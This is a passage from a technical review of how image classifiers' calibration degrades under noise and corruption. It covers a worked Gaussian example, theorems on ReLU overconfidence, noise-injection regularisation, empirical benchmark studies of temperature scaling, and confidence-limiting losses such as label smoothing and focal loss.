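Let the retina classifier rely on a single measurement $x$. Healthy and diseased eyes are equally common. The measurement follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for diseased eyes and −1 for healthy ones. By Bayes' rule the correct logit for disease is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

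$$\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2}=2x$$

A model with this logit is perfectly calibrated on clean data. It predicts "diseased" when $x$ is positive, and its accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.841.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with variance $t^2$ to the measurement. The centres stay where they were and each variance becomes $1+t^2$, so the correct logit becomes

$$\frac{2x}{1+t^2}$$

This is the old logit divided by a temperature of $1+t^2$. A reading of $x=1$ used to mean an 88% chance of disease. With $t=1$ it means 73%, but the unchanged model still outputs 88%.

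At $t=1$ accuracy falls to 0.760, but mean confidence rises from 0.841 to 0.859 because the noise spreads the readings out and pushes more of them far from zero, where the model is most confident. The model is overconfident at every confidence level, so its ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, or 0.099. When the noise increases to $t=2$, accuracy is 0.67, mean confidence is 0.89 and the ECE is 0.22.

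The model's post-processing gap is zero on the clean distribution but positive on the noisy one, where dividing its logits by 2 would lower its loss. Training on clean data could not have removed the gap on the noisy distribution, because the guarantee for proper losses covers only the distribution whose loss was minimised.

The condition Dong and colleagues give for a model to stay calibrated under a shift does not guarantee calibration here either. It applies only to covariate shift, where the probability of disease at a given reading stays the same, and the noise changes that probability, from 88% to 73% at $x=1$.

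One could soften the model's predictions in advance with a fixed temperature. The table gives the ECE for three such temperatures, each correct for one of the noise levels.

| Fixed temperature | Clean inputs | Noise with $t=1$ | Noise with $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0 |

Halving the logits removes the error at $t=1$ but makes the model underconfident by 0.11 on clean inputs, where mean confidence is 0.735 and accuracy is 0.841. A compromise temperature of 1.5 gives an ECE of 0.06 on clean inputs and 0.04 at $t=1$. Accuracy is the same in every row because temperature scaling does not change it. A fixed softening only moves the error from one noise level to another. Label smoothing (training towards softened labels) and focal loss (giving less weight to easy examples) have the same problem to the extent that they lower confidence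 by the same factor everywhere.

For a model that began underconfident, softening in advance would be a mistake at low noise levels.

The example deliberately favors the classifier in one way and disadvantages it in another. The best decision rule stays the same under noise, so training could not recover the lost accuracy, whereas real networks often lose accuracy that better training could recover, which would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The disadvantage is that the classifier receives a single measurement, which provides almost no way to detect a problem.

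### Reading the noise level from the input

If $t$ were available to the model, it could divide each photograph's logit by $1+t^2$ and stay calibrated at every noise level. A single reading of $x=3$ could come from a clear case of disease or a noisy measurement, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and grain in a patch that should be smooth is evidence of noise.

The example can be extended with 100 measurements that are always zero on clean photographs and receive the same noise as $x$. The average of their squares estimates $t^2$. At $t=1$ the estimate is typically within about 0.14 of the true value, so the model would use a temperature between roughly 1.86 and 2.14, close to the correct value of 2. On clean photographs the estimate is exactly zero and the temperature is 1. With these temperatures, the errors in both columns nearly vanish.

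Research on image generators supports the idea. Diffusion models create pictures by removing noise step by step, and most receive the current noise level as an extra input. Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Noise* that some work without it because, when images occupy only a few of the many available dimensions, almost all the noise falls in the others, and its size reveals the noise level. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) checked this on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. On a noise scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty (standard deviation) in the noise level inferred from a single noisy image was about 0.001 at level 0.1 and 0.011 at level 0.9.

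A classifier will only learn to use this information if its training rewards it. With clean training images alone, it has no reason to. If the training set mixes noise levels, the proper-loss argument applies to the mixture, and the best possible prediction becomes

$$P(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\mid x}\,[P(y\mid x,t)]$$

which is the average of the correct predictions for each noise level, weighted by how likely that level is given the input. When the input reveals $t$, the average reduces to the right prediction for that level. With only the single measurement, the same training would give a model that is calibrated on the mixture as a whole but underconfident on its clean part and overconfident on its noisy part.

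So a network can avoid this problem, but that depends on what its training images contain. The generator results concern Gaussian noise, and fog or JPEG compression leaves quite different traces. Even a network that distinguishes Gaussian noise levels perfectly may have learned nothing about how much to lower its confidence in fog.

### High confidence far from the training data

In the worked example, confidence rose because noise pushed readings outwards. A well-known theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes an extreme form of this effect. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of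 the input plus a constant.

Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the logits have the form

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope in that direction, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the confidence tends to 1. If the gap between two classes is $0.5\alpha$, for instance, confidence is 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 only means that the input has to go twice as far to reach the same confidence.

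The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under the weak condition that no region gives two classes identical slopes. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In their test of a CIFAR-10 network, multiplying images of random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence. After they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, more than 99% of the predictions still had confidence above 95%.

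Without scaling, the same network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise images, compared with 0.949 on real test images. Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training set and penalized confident answers to them. Mean confidence on such images fell to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, while the test error stayed at 8.87%. But these results concern wholly unfamiliar inputs, so we can't infer from them what confidence the network should have, or would have, on a grainy photograph of a cat.

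Several later papers remove the problem at infinity by changing the model. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a normal distribution over weights. If $\phi$ is the vector of signals that reaches that layer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the weights, the logit becomes approximately

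$$z=\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi}}$$

Far from the data, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the logit levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The predicted class doesn't change, because $z$ keeps its sign. The proof covers only two classes, and the upper limit on confidence may still be too high. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), makes the uncertainty grow faster with distance, so that confidence falls to chance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar guarantee by adding a class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

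Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, may already help. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps a network's expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. However, their theory covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, and a bounded logit can still be large enough to give 99% confidence.

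All these results describe inputs very far from the training data. Corrupted photographs stay within the range of valid pixel values, where the evidence suggests that confidence falls instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, and found that predictions came closer to a constant as the test inputs got further from the training data. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that constant is roughly the frequency of each class in training, which means low confidence when the classes are equally common.

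Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce signals that line up poorly with the directions the trained weights respond to. These signals shrink as they pass through the later layers, until the network's constant terms determine the output. This is compatible with the work of Hein and colleagues because they make the input larger and larger, whereas Kang and colleagues' supporting theory assumes inputs of limited size. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold.

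The pattern that Kang and colleagues describe does not ensure good calibration. A network whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.75 while its accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.50 fits the pattern but is still overconfident by 0.25.

### Noise injection as a hidden penalty

The remaining question for theory is what happens when training itself includes noise. Adding small random disturbances to a network's signals has, on average, nearly the same effect as adding a particular penalty to the loss. The simplest case is a two-class network with a single input and logit $f(x)$. Add noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the input and expand the loss around the clean value. The terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ average out to zero, and the main term left over is

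$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,f'(x)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $f'(x)$ is the slope of the logit. The penalty therefore favours functions that change slowly as the input changes. It is strongest near the boundary between the classes, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the general version for Gaussian noise added to the input and to every hidden layer:

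$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(J_k^{\top}HJ_k\right)$$

Layer 0 is the input. $J_k$ contains the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the signals in layer $k$, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. Camuto and colleagues show that the penalty discourages rapidly oscillating functions, most strongly in the layers near the output.

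The derivation assumes smooth functions and drops a remainder of higher-order terms. In the reported tests, the remainder was smaller than $R$ at the start of training and over the first 100 steps. This is encouraging but provides little evidence that the same holds for a fully trained network or under strong noise.

The link to calibration is weaker still, because no theorem shows that a network trained with the penalty $R$ will have a small ECE. Camuto and colleagues argue that the penalty lowers measures of a network's complexity, and that earlier experiments had linked lower complexity to better calibration. In their own measurements on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network had an ECE of 0.27 with ordinary training, 0.14 with the penalty and 0.08 with actual noise. Since noise reduced ECE more than the penalty did, the formula seems to omit part of how noise improves calibration. On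 SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a fully connected network had an ECE of 0.04 both with ordinary training and with noise.

These ECEs are for ordinary test images. When Camuto and colleagues added noise to the test images, they measured only accuracy, which fell most slowly for the networks trained with noise in all layers or with the penalty.

The two-class example suggests one reason for the gain on clean images. Training that model on inputs with noise of variance 1 changes its best logit from $2x$ to $x$, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 2. Similar flattening improves calibration even on clean inputs for a network that starts out overconfident by 0.27, but it would worsen clean calibration for one that starts out calibrated or underconfident.

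## What happens when trained image models are given corrupted images

The simplest way to measure how noise affects calibration is to run a trained network, with its weights fixed, on the same photographs at increasing corruption severity. In early tests of this kind, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity. In some later models it falls, at least up to a point. The same change in confidence relative to accuracy can produce both patterns, and it also explains why temperature scaling helps some models under noise and harms others.

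### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, using 80 corrupted copies of each test set (16 corruption types at five severities). They compared ordinary networks with temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out images, and with Bayesian methods that replace fixed weights with distributions over weights. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units and averages the outputs of many such runs, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different starting weights.

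Accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method as the corruption became more severe. At low severity the methods had similarly low ECEs, but at high severity ensembles did best, and dropout tended to beat temperature scaling. The temperature-scaled networks started out well calibrated and then got much worse, though on the image sets they were still better calibrated than the uncorrected networks. But in a test on advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

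Ensembles may do better than single networks because separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence where accuracy has dropped. Their larger number of weights is a less likely explanation, since doubling the filters in ordinary and dropout networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty, but took about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

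A Bayesian method did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet. A version that needs less computation, applied only to the last layer, did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted photographs.

### Slower decay in newer architectures

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 models from 16 families. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, the small filters that a residual network slides across an image. Vision Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, using an architecture developed for language, and MLP-Mixer relies on fully connected layers. On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for these two families than for the others, both before and after temperature scaling.

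Larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images. Under strong corruption, the larger models were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling.

Minderer and colleagues (2021) also found that the architectures best calibrated on clean images tended to be the best calibrated on shifted ones. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that better calibration on clean images usually did not carry over, but they compared ways of correcting or training much the same network rather than different architectures. A correction fitted to clean images can improve calibration on those images without changing how the network responds to noise.

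According to the same paper, chance inflates ECE more for less accurate models, and this bias grows with the number of bins. It can therefore affect any claim that more accurate models are better or worse calibrated. Among residual networks of different sizes and training lengths, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

Minderer and colleagues asked which model a user should prefer when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They compared a large residual network, whose classification error was lower by 0.08, with a small one, whose ECE was lower by 0.009. Users could hand over low-confidence images for a fixed penalty. The large network incurred a lower total penalty at hand-over rates up to 70%. The calibration gap was small, so this result doesn't show which model is preferable when noise widens the gap to 0.2 or more.

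### Models that start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six publicly available ImageNet models. Three were established designs: ResNet-50, ViT (Vision Transformer) and Swin (a transformer that works through local windows). The other three were newer: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. They fitted all calibration corrections on a tenth of the clean validation images and excluded those images from the corrupted test sets, which covered 19 corruption types at five severities.

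The newer models were more accurate on clean ImageNet but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models' calibration error came from underconfidence. Results with 25 and 50 bins were similar, and a gap this large on about 45,000 images is unlikely to be an artefact of binning.

As severity increased, the established models' ECE rose steadily. The newer models lost accuracy too, but their average ECE fell.

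On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021, but it hardly changed Swin's. More flexible corrections did better. For the newer models, the benefit lasted through corruption severities 1 and 2, then shrank quickly. For EVA, every correction Hekler and colleagues tried made calibration worse at severities 4 and 5. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The flexible corrections also lost their advantage over temperature scaling as severity increased, and on the Vision Transformer they did worse than temperature scaling at severity 5.

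### How one shift produces both patterns

Let $g_0$ be a model's mean confidence minus its accuracy on clean images, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. If the model errs in the same direction at all confidence levels, then

$$\text{ECE} = |g_0 + \Delta|$$

Corruption usually makes $\Delta$ positive. As corruption increases, ECE therefore rises steadily if the model starts out calibrated or overconfident, but falls and then rises if it starts out underconfident.

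Temperature scaling on clean images sets $g_0$ to about zero, which leaves an ECE of roughly $\Delta$. The table uses invented numbers to compare an overconfident model ($g_0 = 0.04$) with an underconfident one ($g_0 = -0.09$).

| $\Delta$ | ECE, overconfident at first | ECE, underconfident at first | ECE of either after clean temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
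| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

For the overconfident model, temperature scaling helps at every severity, although its ECE keeps growing, as Ovadia and colleagues found on photographs. For the underconfident model, scaling helps only while $\Delta$ is less than half the initial underconfidence, here 0.045. Beyond that, it makes calibration worse because it has removed underconfidence that would have offset the shift toward overconfidence, which is consistent with the EVA result.

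The table probably understates the damage. Correcting an underconfident model requires a temperature below 1, which raises moderate confidences more than high ones. With two classes and a temperature of 0.5, a confidence of 0.95 rises by 0.05, while one of 0.70 rises by 0.14. Corrupted images produce more moderate confidences, so the correction raises confidence more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

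In Hekler and colleagues' data, the newer models had a better starting point and also shifted less towards overconfidence than the older ones. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption. So the newer models do seem to respond somewhat better to corruption itself.

Even when ECE falls on noisy images, the model is less accurate on them than on clean ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy better only because two errors cancel. In the clinic, an uncorrected ConvNeXt would send too many sharp photographs to a doctor but would offer some protection if the camera became dirty. Temperature scaling would save the doctors' time but remove much of that protection.

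### New photographs and medical images

Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new images collected by the original ImageNet procedure. ECE on this set fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Calibration got much worse for the established models, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same, with a slight improvement for ConvNeXt. The way the images were chosen puts the ResNet-50 in the comparison at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why the established transformers also did badly.

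Temperature scaling still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's on both. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer became better calibrated on both datasets, more so on the milder ImageNet-V2, as expected of models that were not underconfident to begin with. The newer models still had lower ECE after scaling.

The pattern changed when the researchers fine-tuned four of the architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT), starting from their ImageNet weights, on four medical imaging tasks: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four. The datasets ranged from 780 breast images to 109,309 retinal scans. The ECE for breast ultrasound is very uncertain because it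 was measured on only the test portion of the 780 images.

The researchers also applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the skin photographs. ECE rose with classification error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE under corruption, but its ECE no longer fell as error rose, as it had on ImageNet. A clinic that picks a model for its ImageNet-C results therefore can't assume that the model will behave the same way after fine-tuning.

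### Satellite images under cloud and sensor noise

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. For each of four satellite and aerial image datasets, the researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier on each one's output. They then corrupted the test images in three ways at five severities.

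Simulated cloud and shadow covered between about 20% and 100% of the image. Poisson–Gaussian noise imitated a sensor that collects too few photons and adds random error when it reads them out. Motion blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels.

| Test images | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
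| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Poisson–Gaussian, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Poisson–Gaussian, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence. Some conditions were so extreme that nobody could classify the images, such as when cloud covered all of the land. A calibrated model would report very low confidence on those images, but these models did not. As severity rose, handing over the 10% of images on which the models were least confident stopped improving accuracy, because the models made many of their mistakes with high confidence.

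Lehmann and colleagues found that the encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud at severity 3, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order). The apparent disagreement with Minderer and colleagues may arise because all the encoders had a clean ECE between 0.02 and 0.064. Small differences within that range probably reflect chance as much as quality, whereas the 2021 study included models with much larger differences.

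Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per collection, barely changed the satellite encoders' average ECE under cloud at severity 3 (0.400 before and 0.403 after). However, it lowered ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi, the satellite encoder with the highest clean ECE, and raised it by 0.043 for DOFA, another satellite encoder. The largest increase, 0.069, was for Swin-Tiny, a general encoder. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had the highest clean ECE of all 16 encoders (0.064) but the lowest ECE under this cloud. A model that started out underconfident would behave this way.

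Ensembles helped less than in 2019. For Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under full cloud. But each ensemble here was five linear classifiers on one fixed encoder. All five received the same encoder outputs, so their predictions could differ less than those of ten separately trained networks. A Gaussian-process classifier, which keeps a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

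Lehmann and colleagues also investigated why satellite encoders were more overconfident. They compared each encoder's outputs on clean and corrupted images, using an index that equals 1 when corruption leaves the arrangement of the images relative to each other unchanged. The average was about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for general ones. If corruption barely changes the encoder's output, the confidence of the classifier on top is likely to change little too. Ignoring noise is useful when the class is still recognisable, but it also discards evidence that the image is corrupted.

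The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and one encoder is a clear exception. Panopticon's output changed little under corruption (index 0.79), yet it made the fewest confident mistakes on images whose representations had moved a lot.

### Medical encoders

*CRS-Bench* used a similar design to test 15 encoders on medical images, keeping each encoder fixed and putting a simple classifier on top. It applied five degradations at three severities each: blur, JPEG compression, reduced contrast, cropping and Rician noise (typical of magnetic resonance scanners). On photographs of skin lesions, average ECE rose by 0.113 for MedGemma and by 0.094 for MedSigLIP, two of the strongest medical encoders. Across all encoder-dataset pairs, the loss of ranking ability correlated with the rise in ECE at only 0.63.

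In the same benchmark, temperature scaling and three related corrections cut ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests. These tests covered ordinary miscalibration and were separate from the corruption experiment, so they don't show that the improvement would hold on degraded images.

### Temperatures that differ between images

If noise varies from image to image, it makes sense to vary the temperature too. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) gives each image its own temperature. On CIFAR-10 images with motion blur, calibration error still rose with the severity of the blur, but it stayed below that of plain temperature scaling at every severity.

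A more recent method uses only the confidence itself. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set the temperature for an image $x$ to

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of clean held-out images on which the network was no more confident than it is on $x$. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ come from minimising cross-entropy on those images. With $a = b = 1$, for example, an image with median confidence gets a temperature of 1.5, and one with confidence near the bottom gets a temperature close to 2. The method applies a higher temperature to less confident predictions and never changes the predicted class.

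The test used a Vision Transformer and CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with 15 types of corruption. All three columns below are for the same network, and no method was refitted on corrupted images.

| Severity | ECE (%), uncorrected | ECE (%), temperature scaling | ECE (%), quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.79 | 9.43 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 19.00 | 16.79 | 4.24 |
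| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 26.69 | 23.64 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 9.89 |

The adaptive method's ECE of 9.89% at severity 5 is a large improvement, and better than the 15.62% of a rival method that needs sample images from each new setting. But the comparison with temperature scaling makes the adaptive method look better than it should, because the temperature-scaled network was already poorly calibrated on clean images. A single temperature usually removes most of a network's miscalibration on clean images, as it did for Guo and colleagues on the same dataset, but here it only reduced ECE from 10.79% to 9.43%. The adaptive method also slowed the growth in ECE, which rose by about 8 points from clean images to severity 5, compared with about 20 points with temperature scaling.

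Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to ranks being more stable than raw confidences when the input changes. However, their method ranks each image against the clean held-out images, so a corruption that lowers every confidence also lowers every rank, and a lower rank gives a higher temperature. The method may work because this turns a modest drop in confidence into a bigger one. If so, it can do little for mistakes made with full confidence, and the satellite encoders made many of those under cloud.

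Extra flexibility didn't help under corruption. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the straight line with one made of ten segments, ECE on clean images stayed at about 2.25%, but ECE at severity 5 rose to 10.64%. The extra parameters had probably been fitted to details of the clean data that didn't apply to the corrupted images.

### A brain-scan study in which temperature scaling helped

Chanda, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Temperature Scaling Calibration Effectiveness for CNNs under Varying Noise Levels*, were more favourable to plain temperature scaling. They trained a small convolutional network to detect tumours in brain scans and tested it under Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper, speckle and uniform noise. They concluded that temperature scaling significantly lowered ECE and negative log-likelihood under all five.

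The detailed results are more mixed. Across 19 combinations of noise type and strength, ECE fell in 12, stayed the same in two and rose in five. Negative log-likelihood fell in 17. Temperature scaling helped in at least one setting for four of the noise types, but ECE never fell for Poisson noise.

The changes in ECE are also tiny. With Gaussian noise, for example, the largest improvement was from 0.021 to 0.009. The simulations by Roelofs and colleagues described earlier suggest that the test set of 921 scans was far too small to measure such differences reliably. The numbers of missed tumours and false alarms also changed between the measurements taken before and after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, so something else must have differed too.

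Still, the main finding is plausible and compatible with the failures in other studies. Chanda and colleagues report a separate temperature for each noise setting, from 1.175 to 1.581, which suggests that they fitted each one to data with matching noise. The Ovadia, Hekler and Lehmann groups each fitted one temperature on clean images and then applied it to noisy ones. The earlier example with a single retinal measurement showed the same difference.

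The brain-scan test was also much milder. The network had trained on images with added noise, and its accuracy stayed between about 0.95 and 0.98 in every setting. When accuracy hardly falls, there is little new overconfidence to correct. A hospital could reasonably use temperature scaling if it has one scanner, a known noise level and labelled scans from that scanner. If the noise is unpredictable, the brain-scan study is only weak evidence that temperature scaling will work.

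### Why these tests can't isolate the training objective

The models in these comparisons differ in architecture, training data, augmentation (random changes to the training images) and objective, usually all at once. Hekler and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences made the newer models underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues also note that their satellite and general encoders differ in size and design, and that training on ordinary photographs often includes blur and colour changes that satellite training mostly leaves out.

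More training data alone seems unlikely to explain why ECE fell in the three newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested. Minderer and colleagues compared residual networks whose initial training used 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, one such network had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 on clean ImageNet, so the amount of data made almost no difference. They suggested that architecture was a major influence. The Vision Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested had also trained first on a much larger version of ImageNet, like the three newer models, but it didn't show the same fall in ECE.

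The skin-lesion results also suggest that architecture does not explain the falling pattern, because ConvNeXt and BEiT lost it after fine-tuning even though their designs stayed the same. Hekler and colleagues take this as evidence that training matters more than architecture, particularly extensive training on similar images. But fine-tuning changed the data, the number of classes and the training procedure at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

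Two studies of brain scans show that older architectures can be underconfident too. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026), a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer were both mildly underconfident on clean scans, with ECEs of 0.072 and 0.066 and an average fitted temperature of 0.62. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68 for a range of networks, all trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing is a likely cause, since it trains networks to make less confident predictions. But the temperatures alone can't show how much of the underconfidence came from smoothing, because the study didn't also train the same networks on the same scans with ordinary labels.

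## Experiments with losses and penalties that limit confidence

To isolate the effect of a training objective, researchers train the same network on the same images several times, changing only the objective. The experiments below use only clean training images, so any benefit on noisy images has to carry over from training on clean ones.

A training objective can lower ECE on noisy images by making the gap between confidence and accuracy grow more slowly as noise increases, or by just lowering confidence on all inputs, so that the network starts further from overconfidence. Temperature scaling can lower confidence this way without retraining, so a new objective needs to achieve lower ECE than an ordinary network with a fitted temperature.

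### Label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss

*Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes label smoothing and entropy regularisation as explicit penalties on overconfidence, and focal loss as an implicit one.

Label smoothing changes the target. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the loss becomes

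$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k} t_k \ln p_k, \qquad t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For a healthy retina, three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933 for healthy and 0.033 for each stage of disease. The earlier prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has a loss of 0.51. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.29 when the prediction equals the target, and rises again as confidence in "healthy" increases further. A prediction of 0.999 for healthy, with the rest split evenly between the other two classes, also has a loss of 0.51.

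Entropy regularisation keeps the original target but rewards spread-out probabilities:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the labelled class. The retina prediction has an entropy of 0.83, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its loss falls from 0.41 to 0.32. A fully certain prediction has zero entropy, so its loss stays the same.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

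$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the retina's loss drops from 0.41 to 0.046. When the labelled class has a probability of 0.95, the gradient that raises its logit is about 136 times weaker than under cross-entropy. Training therefore largely stops increasing the network's confidence on easy examples.

All three losses depart from the true probabilities on purpose. The table shows which prediction gives the lowest expected loss in a two-class problem.

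| True probability | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | Entropy regularisation, $\beta=0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |

Under label smoothing, the best prediction for class $k$ is $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$, where $q_k$ is the true probability of that class. Focal loss has the largest bias, and its best prediction is 0.69 when the true probability is 0.90. Horowitz and Gal point out that neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper scoring rule, so they keep plain cross-entropy as the main loss in their own method.

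These losses can still improve calibration. When a network has memorised its training set (the last row of the table), cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher confidence, while label smoothing stops doing so at 0.95 and focal loss does so more weakly as confidence rises. Either bias can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

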